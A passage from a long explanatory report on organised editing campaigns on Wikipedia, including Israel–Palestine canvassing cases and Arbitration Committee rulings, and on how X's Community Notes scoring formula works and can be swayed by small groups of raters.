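Removing an entrenched group required authority from outside the group. In the Croatian case, seven years passed between the 2013 request for comment and the ban on Kubura. If Andrei's dates are right, the Russian group also lasted about seven years. The Foundation acted against the Chinese users about two months after HKFP's report, although its own investigation may have started earlier.

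The group's political direction did not seem to matter. In 2013, the Foundation replaced the administrators of the Chechen Wikipedia, who, according to The Insider, were exiles campaigning for an independent Chechnya. They had put a separatist flag on the main page and insulted the region's pro-Putin leader in articles about him.

Local bodies can act faster if the group has not taken them over and someone brings them proof. In 2009, 24 Russian Wikipedia users began using a private mailing list to coordinate pro-Azerbaijani edits. An Armenian got onto the list, published its contents and took them to the arbitration committee. The group's influence lasted only about a year.

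The Foundation's speed has drawbacks. Volunteers argued the Croatian case in public, and anyone could read the complaints. With the Chinese and Serbian bans, outsiders had to trust that the Foundation was right. Secrecy may protect witnesses, especially where the police could become involved, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Removing administrators also leaves fewer people to do the routine work. Three more Serbian administrators asked to give up their powers shortly after the 2026 bans, and by late April the edition had only ten active administrators.

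Open access to administrative posts mainly helps prevent capture. A newcomer to the early Serbian edition could become an administrator in a month, but such openness only helps while the people in charge are willing to let newcomers in. Open access can also let in a disciplined group, as the Foundation feared would happen in the Chinese elections. The Serbian edition's later voting rules reduced this risk by requiring some editing history.

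*Ideological mix among administrators* is harder to arrange because nobody can order it. In the Serbian edition, it grew out of early open recruitment. Andrei's experience suggests that two opposing camps can also lead to paralysis. He says disputes on the Russian edition used to get settled because a large neutral group stood between the two sides, but that group was gone after 2014. The Serbian editors who praised their even split did not describe that problem. Perhaps a balance of partisans works only while neither side controls the body that settles their disputes.

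Written limits on administrators' powers would have given Croatian editors a procedure for removing Kubura's allies, but someone would still have had to enforce it. The Croatian group could also quote rules to silence people. If The Insider is right, a formal arbitration committee did not protect the Russian edition once the Russian group's members sat on it. By July 2022, about twenty months after the ban on Kubura, the new Croatian administrators had added basic rules about their own conduct, but their policy on blocking was still a draft that October.

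## Organised editing campaigns on English Wikipedia

Organised groups on English Wikipedia have tried to win particular disputes, such as whether an article should exist, what its title should be, or which newspapers count as reliable sources. Often only a few dozen people take part in these disputes. Nobody has shown that a political group ever took over the whole edition, as a small circle of administrators did with the Croatian one. English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators, so a group would need to win far more administrator positions to control it.

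### How a campaign works

A campaign usually begins on an email list or chat server that few other editors look at. Organisers find sympathisers, teach them Wikipedia's rules and send them links to discussions, where they all support the same side. The number of people on each side is not supposed to decide the outcome, but when both sides cite a plausible policy, a majority of twenty to eight can look like a consensus.

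Experienced editors are more useful to a campaign than new recruits because they know which policies to cite and when to reopen an old question, and they can keep arguing until their opponents give up. Conscientious editors do most of these things too, so it is rarely possible to identify a campaign from the edits alone.

In 2008, the pro-Palestinian website Electronic Intifada published emails from a private group set up by CAMERA, an American organisation that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media. The messages advised volunteers to choose usernames that hid their sympathies, to edit unrelated articles first, and to work towards becoming administrators. Wikipedia administrators sanctioned five editors.

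In 2009, somebody leaked the archive of a private mailing list for editors of articles about Eastern Europe. Many of these editors were critical of Russia and the Soviet Union. Members had used the list to alert one another to disputes and ask for support. The Arbitration Committee sanctioned several of them that December, including a former administrator.

Wikipedia's rule against canvassing lets people publicise a discussion. An editor can post a neutral notice on a public noticeboard, or alert everyone who took part in an earlier debate on the subject. Editors who judge a complaint consider how many people received the message, how neutral its wording was, whether its recipients mostly favoured one side, and whether the sender kept it secret.

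Working together off the site is not always an offence either. In 2022, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee ruled on a dispute involving Guerrilla Skepticism on Wikipedia, a group that trains volunteers to write about pseudoscience. According to its noticeboard, the Committee advised the group to set up a public presence on Wikipedia to reduce suspicion and let other editors comment on the training.

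### Canvassing on both sides of the Israel–Palestine dispute

Fights over articles about Israel and the Palestinians intensified after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. From at least that month, one or more banned users asked editors to help promote a pro-Israel point of view. In a January 2024 ruling on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, the Committee listed 15 discussions targeted in this way. Four were debates over whether to delete articles, including one on denial of the Nakba, the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948. Another concerned how the main article on the war should describe sexual violence.

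The banned users could not edit, so they asked other people to make changes for them. The Committee decided that three editors had "most likely" made such edits, and it banned two of them from Wikipedia and barred the third from the topic. It had private information and technical data about the accounts but still could not be certain. It also asked the Wikimedia Foundation for technical help to stop the abuse.

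The best-documented pro-Palestinian campaign ran on the Discord chat server of Tech for Palestine, an activist group. An editor infiltrated the server's Wikipedia channel and took screenshots covering February to September 2024, which fill a 244-page dossier. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) published the dossier and described what the channel's members did. The newspaper is sympathetic to Israel, and most of the editors it quotes criticise the channel, but the screenshots show the members' work in unusual detail.

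One organiser kept a table on Wikipedia that matched articles with the volunteers working on them. The organiser also supplied a list of celebrities who had signed a letter calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, along with a sentence to insert in their articles. Other volunteers added ceasefire resolutions to articles about American cities. The group drafted a passage for the article on the supermarket chain Lidl about stores that had mislabelled Israeli products. According to the newspaper, the campaign probably affected at least 114 articles.

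Someone who follows the disputes over Gaza is unlikely to watch a supermarket's article, so small additions there can last. Other editors removed many of the insertions from celebrities' articles, but the sentence was still in those on Bradley Cooper and Jessica Chastain when the newspaper checked in March 2025, about six months after the channel closed to the public.

In December 2024, the Committee banned the editor Ïvana, whom the channel had billed as its resident Wikipedia expert. It found that Ïvana had made edits requested from outside Wikipedia and had encouraged others to cheat the entry rules. Ïvana admitted joining an outside group but denied canvassing, and claimed to have mostly answered newcomers' basic questions. The Committee also barred another member from the topic and took away a third editor's right to edit restricted pages. That editor accepted the judgment but complained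 that the Committee was giving in to politically motivated intimidation.

The Committee had not read the whole dossier. Its compiler reports emailing a download link that September, but CaptainEek, a Committee member, later explained that arbitrators had learned from years of caution about email not to click on such links. CaptainEek apologised after the newspaper published the file. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Committee decided it had already dealt adequately with the people named in the dossier, many of whom had made only a handful of edits. But it banned two more editors, only one of whom appeared in the dossier, for off-site coordination based on other private evidence.

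A public investigation into whether those two editors and two others were working together had ended without action. The Committee reached a different result because people had sent it evidence that other editors could not see. But the Committee's 15 volunteers must find time to read all such evidence. One arbitrator told editors that somebody had forgotten a couple of emails "out of literally thousands".

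A blog called The Wikipedia Flood, which monitors what it considers anti-Israel editing, complained that the Committee had treated the Tech for Palestine group more gently than earlier pro-Israel canvassers. The first round of sanctions partly supports the complaint, because the Committee banned two of the three pro-Israel editors but only one member of the Discord channel. But the pro-Israel editors had apparently worked for people who were already banned, and the Committee made no such finding about the Discord group. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, a Wikipedia administrator, told the *Jewish Journal* that the Committee usually bans the leaders of a canvassing campaign and bars the rest from the topic. The Tech for Palestine sanctions fit that pattern.

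### Entry thresholds and revert limits

Since 2015, people have needed an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits to change articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict. Newer users can suggest changes on the talk page. The threshold prevents an activist with a large following from sending thousands of new users to rewrite an article the same day. It also makes sockpuppets more work, because a banned user has to make another 500 edits with every replacement account.

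Meeting the requirement of 500 edits and 30 days can take fairly little effort for someone who knows where to look. Advice that circulated among the Tech for Palestine volunteers pointed to a list of almost 150,000 articles with small citation errors that anyone could fix. At one fix a minute, a volunteer could make the edits in just over eight hours, then wait for the rest of the 30 days to pass.

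Wikipedians call this gaming, but they struggle to define it. Kelly pointed out that newcomers who are told to make 500 edits will logically try to do so. A sudden switch from tiny repairs to partisan editing is suspicious, though an honest newcomer who cares about the conflict might do the same. When one editor reported another for this pattern, administrators closed the case without action. The Committee later decided that the accused editor had gamed the threshold, but did not publish its evidence.

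A second restriction limits how quickly editors can undo one another's work. On most of Wikipedia, a person can make up to three reverts to a page in 24 hours, but on pages about the Arab–Israeli conflict the limit is one. The limit slows a fight between two people, but it helps less against a group because it applies to each person separately. Three allies can make three reverts a day while a lone opponent can make only one. If the allies arrange their turns in private, each appears to be following the rule.

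### The January 2025 ruling

By late 2024, the conflict was taking up a large share of Wikipedia's disciplinary work. *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics* (Barkeep49, 2025) found that 81 of the 173 reports administrators closed that year under the Committee's earlier rulings, or 47%, concerned Israel and Palestine. The typical report on this topic took about five days to settle, the same as reports overall.

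The number of people involved seemed to delay cases more than their difficulty did, although Barkeep49, who had served on the Committee, had expected the hardest cases to stay open longest. Administrators coped reasonably well when one editor reported another, but found it much harder to agree when a report involved several people. Three of the year's five slowest cases were of this kind, and administrators resolved two of those three by concentrating on one or two editors and treating everyone else as a single group. A process designed for individuals is therefore weakest against the group behaviour that a campaign produces.

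Administrators referred some of these reports to the Committee, which opened a full case. Editors then submitted evidence, and *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024) summarised some of it for Wikipedia's community newspaper. One analysis covered 12 long arguments about the article on Zionism, where the same people kept returning and sockpuppets were a major problem. Another found that editors voted in factions on proposals to rename articles, according to their views on the conflict. A third contained an accusation that editors repeated the same discussions to wear down their opponents.

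These were submissions from editors and not findings by the Committee, and honest bias alone could explain the voting in factions.

The Committee closed the case on 23 January 2025 and indefinitely barred eight editors from the topic, six on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israel side. All eight can appeal after a year. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reports that the grounds included non-neutral editing, edit warring and incivility. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that the Committee voted 8–6 against banning one of the pro-Israel editors from the whole site. The Committee gave that editor a suspended ban instead.

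Activists quickly used the ruling to support their cause. Pirate Wires (2025), an American publication that had accused about 40 editors of hijacking the topic, reported that the Committee had banned six of them for coordinated editing. It left out the two pro-Israel editors. The stated grounds were disruptive conduct, so the ruling did not establish whether the six had worked to a common plan. Pirate Wires also credited its article with prompting the investigation, although administrators' referrals formally opened the case.

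The ADL also had a stake in the outcome. In June 2024, Wikipedia editors had declared it a generally unreliable source on the conflict, and the ADL accused five of the barred editors of campaigning in bad faith to discredit it. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, welcomed the ruling. The blogger behind The Wikipedia Flood shares many of the ADL's complaints but did not see why Greenblatt welcomed it, and told the *Jewish Journal* that the Committee had said nothing about the ADL and had punished bad behaviour rather than bad information.

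The ruling also gave administrators a new sanction called the *balanced editing restriction*. Someone under it can make no more than a third of their edits on the topic over any 30-day period. To make 60 edits on the conflict, they would have to make 120 elsewhere. They also can't discuss the topic on the pages where editors debate deletions and rate sources, but they can still vote on an article's title because that vote takes place on its talk page.

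Kelly, who helped write the restriction, said that administrators can impose it if they think it would do more good than harm, without establishing a person's motives. They do not need to know whether someone is following instructions or just cares intensely about one subject. This also means that they can restrict people who have broken no rule. One arbitrator, Guerillero, predicted that within two years editors would either have forgotten the restriction or be stuck in a quagmire over it, but thought it was worth a try.

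### The bans of 2026

In March 2026, Pirate Wires reported that Wikipedia had banned Iskandar323, one of the six pro-Palestinian editors, from the entire site after a unanimous vote in January. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says* also dates the vote to January, but says that the Committee split 7–5. It attributes the ban to repeated violations of the earlier topic ban.

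JNS, a pro-Israel news agency, is probably right about the vote. It gives an exact count and had no obvious motive to invent five votes against a ban it presented as good news. But neither outlet reproduces the Committee's own record, so the evidence for the margin still comes from press reports. March appears to be when Pirate Wires published its story, not when the Committee voted.

On 28 April, the Committee voted 12–0 to ban M.Bitton, another prolific editor of articles on the conflict. One arbitrator called M.Bitton's conduct "deeply corrosive to the collaborative environment". Administrators have also barred the editor TarnishedPath from the topic without a new Committee case, as JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports.

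The restrictions widened as the conflict spread. On 20 March 2026, the Committee confirmed that they covered hostilities between Iran and Israel, including that year's war. On Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page, one editor who supported the change warned against extending the restrictions to all Israeli and Palestinian politics. Some people were already complaining that the entry threshold kept them out of subjects they knew well.

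Larry Sanger's ban in June came from a different part of the system. While editors were debating whether to approve his recruitment project, WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, he shared a link to the debate with his roughly 90,000 followers on X. "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," he wrote, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. When someone asked if they could still join, he replied that answering might get him blocked.

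*An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors discussed Sanger's conduct and banned him on 22 June. According to Gizmodo, his Wikipedia contributions page shows an indefinite block and links to a note recording "general agreement" that he had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build an encyclopedia. According to the note, many editors also thought he had called for *outing*, which means exposing the real identities of anonymous editors.

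Sanger's post was public and almost neutrally worded, which counts in his favour, but it went to a huge audience that was likely to share his views. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia administrator, says Sanger had ignored a warning about similar behaviour two months earlier. Editors also objected to an Indian podcast interview, reported by The Jewish Chronicle, in which he urged critics of Wikipedia's treatment of Hinduism to join his project and "learn how to play the game".

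Sanger's complaints about the procedure are stronger. Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but somebody banned him sooner, and editors had to lift the ban and reimpose it after the 72 hours had passed. He called the process a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutors and judges. Wikipedia does not claim to run trials, and an elected arbitrator closed the final discussion. Still, whichever editors chose to take part decided whether he had improperly brought in outsiders, and many of them had reason to dislike his campaign against Wikipedia's leadership.

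### Whether restrictions improve articles

Counting bans is much easier than finding out whether they made articles better. The largest relevant study is about *page protection*, which stops some people from editing a page. Fewer than 1% of English Wikipedia's pages are protected at any one time, but protected pages received about 15% of its page views in 2022.

Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Protection from Evil and Good*, studied articles that editors had asked administrators to protect. They matched 24,154 articles whose requests succeeded with articles whose requests failed but that were similar in recent edits and reverts, length, quality and subject, then followed each pair for 13 weeks. Comparing all protected articles with all others would have been misleading, because administrators tend to protect pages that are already in trouble.

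The average effects were tiny. Protection lasting a week or more initially lowered an article's quality by just under 2% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely articles' scores vary. By the twelfth week, quality had risen to about 2% above its starting point. For articles that were poor to begin with, a week's protection initially lowered quality by about 4% of a standard deviation, though they mostly recovered. Good articles gained about 6% by the twelfth week, but that estimate is not statistically significant in the 2023 version of the paper.

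Ruprechter and colleagues suggest that protection keeps vandals away from good articles but also keeps out people who would have improved bad ones. Most protections in the study only required an account at least four days old with at least ten edits, so the results may not apply to the much stricter threshold for articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict. The quality score is also based on features such as length, headings and references, so a thoroughly slanted article could still score highly if it was well organised and had hundreds of references.

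For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Laura Kurek, Ceren Budak and Eric Gilbert interviewed 13 experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war between Russia and Ukraine. The editors had seen a lot of disruptive editing from supporters of both countries, but no clear evidence of an operation run by either government. They thought Wikipedia's existing rules could deal with the disruption and that the site resisted false information better than social media did, though maintaining the articles took them a lot of time.

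These editors knew the articles well, but they were also judging their own work. They could easily have missed a patient campaign by people who followed the rules. Their account is better evidence that Wikipedia can handle obvious disruption, including from both sides, than that nobody organised a subtler campaign.

### The problem of a like-minded majority

Several editors who spoke to the *Jewish Journal* after the January 2025 ruling said it had not addressed the real problem. One said the bad articles and the large number of anti-Israel editors remained. Shlomit Lir, a University of Haifa researcher who studies Wikipedia, later told JNS that nearly 100 editors were involved and that banning a few of them did not fix what they had written.

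On this view, the rules catch people who coordinate carelessly or lose their tempers, while a polite majority that already agrees can outvote everyone else without messaging one another. Punishing both sides could even leave the majority with a larger share of the remaining editors. Suppose 40 editors on one side face 10 on the other, and the Committee removes six from the larger group and two from the smaller. The larger group would go from 4 times the size of the smaller to 4.25 times, despite losing three times as many editors.

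In a partial reply, Kelly told the *Jewish Journal* that some of the barred editors had built up so much goodwill over the years that individual administrators hesitated to act against them. Their removal could encourage experienced editors who had avoided the topic because it was so unpleasant to take part, and the entry threshold meant newcomers could not immediately replace them. Counting the editors on each side also ignores differences in how active they are, and a few persistent people can dominate an argument. If those people leave, the result could change even if the majority remains.

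The Committee also has a good reason to judge conduct and not opinions. It has no authority to decide what articles should say. If it punished editors for agreeing with one another, it would punish those who sincerely share a bias along with those who secretly coordinate, and it would need an official view of the conflict to know which agreements were suspicious. During the January 2025 case, it considered restricting words such as "massacre" and "genocide" in titles unless editors had agreed on them. The proposal failed, and one editor told the *Jewish Journal* that it was the only measure that would have made a meaningful difference.

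Research on American politics suggests that the critics are right to worry about who edits. *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, measured the slant of about 28,000 articles by how often each used phrases favoured by Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Wikipedia's early articles leaned Democratic, but the average slant shrank over the following decade, mainly because people wrote new articles that leaned the other way. Most individual articles changed only slightly, so a reader of any one article could still get a slanted account.

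In a later paper, *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* articles on the same political subjects. Wikipedia's were more slanted towards Democratic views, but the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. This gives some support to the idea that open editing corrects itself when enough people work on an article. On many of the pages that Tech for Palestine volunteers chose, the passages they added were unlikely to get that much attention from other editors.

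In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that articles with a balanced mix of liberal and conservative editors tended to be of higher quality than articles with a one-sided group. The difference was largest for political subjects, but it also appeared in articles on social issues and science. The researchers estimated editors' politics from how much each editor contributed to articles on liberal or conservative subjects, then surveyed some editors to check the method.

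The mixed groups' arguments were longer, stuck more closely to the content, and relied more on Wikipedia's policies. Some of the difference could be due to the subjects, since an important topic may attract both a wider range of people and more careful work. American liberals and conservatives may also find it easier to work together than people whose relatives are caught up in a war. Even so, the results count against the view that a like-minded majority does no harm as long as it behaves well.

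Wikipedia cannot assign a balanced group to each article, because volunteers choose what to edit. It depends on people with missing viewpoints choosing to join and stay. Its rules allow recruiting them. Britta Gustafson, who defended Sanger's ban in Techdirt, agreed that trying to start his diversity project was not an offence in itself. An organiser may invite conservatives, Israelis or Palestinians to become editors, but may not call on them to win a particular vote. However, many people first become interested in editing when they hear that their side is losing a vote.

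## How Community Notes requires agreement across political lines

Like Wikipedia, X cannot choose who takes part in a dispute. Community Notes volunteers mostly rate notes they come across while browsing, so a politician's supporters may outnumber other raters on that politician's posts. X uses bridging to correct for this imbalance after the ratings come in.

### The scoring formula

X's scoring program turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict all those numbers with a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), a team at Twitter, published in *Birdwatch*:

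$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, is a global average of how generous raters are. The second, $i_u$, is the rater's leniency, so praise from someone who likes every note counts for less. The third, $i_n$, is the note intercept, the note's own helpfulness score. The last two values, $f_u$ and $f_n$, place the rater and the note on a number line. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

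The program adjusts all the values together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. People who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the line.

In practice, the line mostly follows party politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) estimated X users' politics from the members of parliament they followed. In all 13 countries it examined, the line reflected the main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

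X displays a note if its intercept reaches about 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and notes in between stayed undecided. The program also ran twice, and the second run, which produced the final scores, excluded roughly half of the raters. It dropped those whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poor notes.

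### Why one-sided support does not count

A simplified example shows what the viewpoint term does. Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, nobody is unusually lenient or harsh, and the global average is 0.17. Everyone on the first side rates a note 1, and everyone on the second side rates it 0. The program needs values that satisfy both of these equations:

$$0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.17 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

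Adding the two equations and dividing by two gives $0.17 + i_n = 0.50$, so the note intercept is 0.33 and the note stays hidden. Its viewpoint value of 0.50 accounts for the whole difference between the two sides.

The equations do not include the number of people on each side. If 90 raters are on the first side and 10 on the second, the note has 90% support, but the same two values still predict every rating perfectly, so the score remains 0.33.

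If 80% of each side calls a second note helpful, the average rating is 0.80 on both sides, so ratings don't depend on viewpoint and $f_n$ is zero. The intercept is 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63, and X displays the note. Birdwatch's original rule required 84% of all ratings to be positive, so it would have displayed the partisan note, which had 90%, but not this one, which had 80%.

If the second side never rates the first note, only the first equation remains, and many pairs of values would satisfy it. The real program chooses among them by penalising large values, a standard technique called *regularisation*. The penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints, so the program attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. In this example, the intercept would get only about a sixth of the available 0.83, or 0.14, so unanimous praise from one side would leave the note far short of 0.40.

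A note can still pass without majority approval on both sides. In the simplified version, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval minus 0.17, so a note that everyone on one side likes needs approval from only 14% of the other side. The real system is stricter because of the penalty and because X has added further checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that one of these checks blocks notes whose viewpoint value is too far from zero.

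### Tests of the new rule

Twitter tested bridging on 7,387 users in December 2021, before adopting it. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues also reported that members of both parties found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

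Twitter used that survey to choose among eight scoring methods, which tends to overstate the chosen method's effect. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. Some of the notes in that survey were slightly too weak to display, so the true effect could be higher, but Twitter did not test the old rule again.

Bertani and colleagues mapped who rated whose notes before and after the change in March 2022 and measured how cleanly the volunteers split into two hostile camps. The split weakened after the change, from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where a higher number means a cleaner split, but the share of relationships that were mostly negative rose from 32% to 39%. People who took part in both periods showed the same pattern, so newcomers cannot fully explain it, though other changes on the platform might.

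The team also asked outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The team chose the notes without regard to whether X had approved them, so the scores measure how well volunteers wrote rather than how well the rule works for selecting good notes.

### Most notes never appear

By the end of January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. X rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and left 88.1% undecided. These figures come from *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which several X employees co-wrote. About 60% of raters' individual ratings were "helpful", so the raters were not especially harsh. Some researchers report display rates closer to 11%, mainly because they exclude notes with fewer than five ratings.

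Some undecided notes have been rated by hardly anyone, while others have plenty of support, nearly all from one side. More volunteers would help the first kind much more than the second. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026 and separates the two kinds for notes written by AI accounts. About 22,500 of those notes were undecided. Only 7,040 were short of ratings, and a filter had blocked the rest because opinion on them was too polarised.

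About 1.41 million accounts had enrolled in Community Notes by March 2026, but fewer people actively rate notes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found that the number of active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that the busiest 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings and the busiest 10% cast 61.5%. A heavy rater cannot vote twice on the same note, but heavy raters strongly influence where the program places everyone else on the line.

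### Why displayed notes disappear

The program keeps collecting ratings after X displays a note, and X hides the note if its score falls too far. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes and later hid 13,202 of them (30.2%).

The researchers counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after it first appeared publicly. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared. The jump was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that lasted. Most of the new ratings were positive.

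The researchers then sorted raters by how often they had previously agreed with the note's author. Once a note appeared, the author's usual allies became more supportive and opponents became more negative. The two groups moved furthest apart on notes that later disappeared. The opponents cast only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours, but their ratings matter a great deal under bridging. When the team reran X's scoring code without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

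Those opponents may have had good reasons. Leaving out people who usually disagree with an author would raise the score of many notes, good or bad, and the team did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. The team argues that quality was probably not the main problem, because earlier studies found that displayed notes were reliable and because opponents turned most clearly against notes that cited high-quality sources. This evidence is suggestive, but a note that barely reached a score of 0.40 could also fall back below it as more ratings arrived, without any backlash.

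Notes about politics or health, and notes on posts by left-leaning authors, were more likely than others to disappear, but no one can tell from the ratings whether the cause was honest bias, strategic misreporting or coordination. The 30.2% figure may be out of date because X now has a waiting period to gather more ratings on notes that have provisionally passed.

New raters arrive quickly once a note appears, as Jay Baxter argued, but the study does not show that most of the notes they remove are bad.

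### Silence on divisive claims

Bridging protects a minority from a majority that wants to attach its opinions to other people's posts, but it also lets a minority keep a note hidden. In the simplified example, suppose 90 raters are on one side and 10 on the other, and 80% of each side calls a note helpful. If five of the smaller side's eight supporters change their minds, that side's support drops from 80% to 30% and the intercept falls from 0.63 to 0.38. The note disappears even though 75 of the 100 raters still find it helpful. Five people on the larger side could not have hidden the note by changing their minds. Attackers can exploit this weakness, but ordinary disagreement can also hide a note this way.

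The effect is visible during elections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same period, a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which few people of any party want to defend.

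Poor quality does not seem to fully explain why X doesn't display more election notes. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 notes with the most votes around the 2024 American elections and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had displayed only two. The sample is tiny, and the result relies on their own judgment.

A clearer case came from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his, and somebody took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration checked the county's records and called the claim false.

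DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the same false claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings, but their raters were deadlocked. The requirement for agreement across political lines also kept eight notes defending the claim hidden.

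DiResta concludes that when one party's supporters are determined to believe something, they may be able to veto basic facts. This probably happened here, but she examined the notes and their status, not how each side had rated them. Twitter's team accepted this kind of failure when it designed the formula because it considered showing a bad note worse than leaving a good one hidden.

Better writing might resolve some of the deadlocks. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of political notes by AI accounts but 5.7% of those by people. Raters were less likely to object that the AI notes were argumentative or speculative. The AI accounts may also have chosen easier posts, so the gap does not prove they could have settled an argument like the one in Los Angeles.

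Some notes may go unshown because the formula measures every disagreement on a single scale. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second divide that was largely independent of left and right. They think it reflects trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine had the most extreme scores on it. Adding a second scale noticeably improved predictions of ratings that were not used in the fitting, and adding a third made almost no further difference.

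This affects notes that people on the left and right rate alike. Among such notes with at least 100 ratings, X displayed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note about vaccines could fail because distrustful people in both parties reject it, even if trusting people in both parties approve of it. The program would record the note as mediocre, with no sign that it had support in both parties.

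Adding the second line would not by itself get these notes shown, because their intercepts stay low even when the model is refitted with it. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across one divide or both, and even fewer notes would appear if it required both. Anyone who used the formula for another purpose, such as training AI, would face the same choice.

De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that people across the political spectrum trust Community Notes partly because X displays few notes on the most bitter disputes. If it displayed more, more people would see notes they considered unfair. Nobody has tested this directly, but if they are right, X could not simply lower the threshold for displaying notes and keep the same level of trust.

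### Adoption by other platforms

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes, based on X's published algorithm. By that September, it reported that it had more than 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, and had displayed 6% of the notes. TikTok had 80,000 qualified contributors when it launched a similar feature, Footnotes, in July 2025, but it kept its professional fact-checkers. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, and Selvam and colleagues list its owner, Google, among the companies that now use such a system.

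As of December 2025, Meta and TikTok had not released their contributors' ratings, so outsiders could not check how either system treated divisive claims. Outsiders can check X's system. *Request a Note* (2025) reran X's scoring code and got the same result as X for 99.7% of notes. But X keeps only its latest data online, and its releases have shrunk. Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million usable ratings from the release of 14 June 2026, while the release three weeks later contained only 55.7 million.

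## Attempts to manipulate Community Notes and the repairs that followed

People who try to manipulate Community Notes usually want either to hide an accurate note that embarrasses their side or to get X to display a misleading note on an opponent's post. Hiding a note is easier because a group can break an agreement among raters without creating or faking one. Most of the campaigns that outsiders have documented tried to hide notes. The best evidence that a group could fake an agreement comes from an experiment by people who work on the system.

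### Why a few votes can hide a note

In the simplified version of X's formula, a note's score is the average of the two sides' approval minus 0.17, and X displays the note at 0.40. Take a note that 80% of each side finds helpful, and suppose the smaller side has only ten raters, eight of whom approve. The note scores 0.63. Then 14 more people, whose past ratings place them on the smaller side, all call it not helpful. Approval on that side falls from eight in 10 to eight in 24, and the score becomes:

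$$\frac{0.80 + 8/24}{2} - 0.17 = 0.397$$

That is just too low for the note to be shown. The 14 newcomers can hide it whether the larger side has 90 raters, which makes them about 12% of everyone who rated the note, or 990, which makes them 1.4%. If the larger side has 90 raters, hiding the same note by joining that side instead would take 122 people.

A note that X is already showing is slightly harder to remove. In some cases its score has to fall below 0.39, according to Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford University and X. In the example, that would take 16 hostile raters instead of 14. X also locks a note's status after two weeks, which limits the time a group has to hide it.

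The real program would give somewhat different numbers, but a small group still has the most influence on notes that few people from one side have rated.

### Campaigns to hide notes

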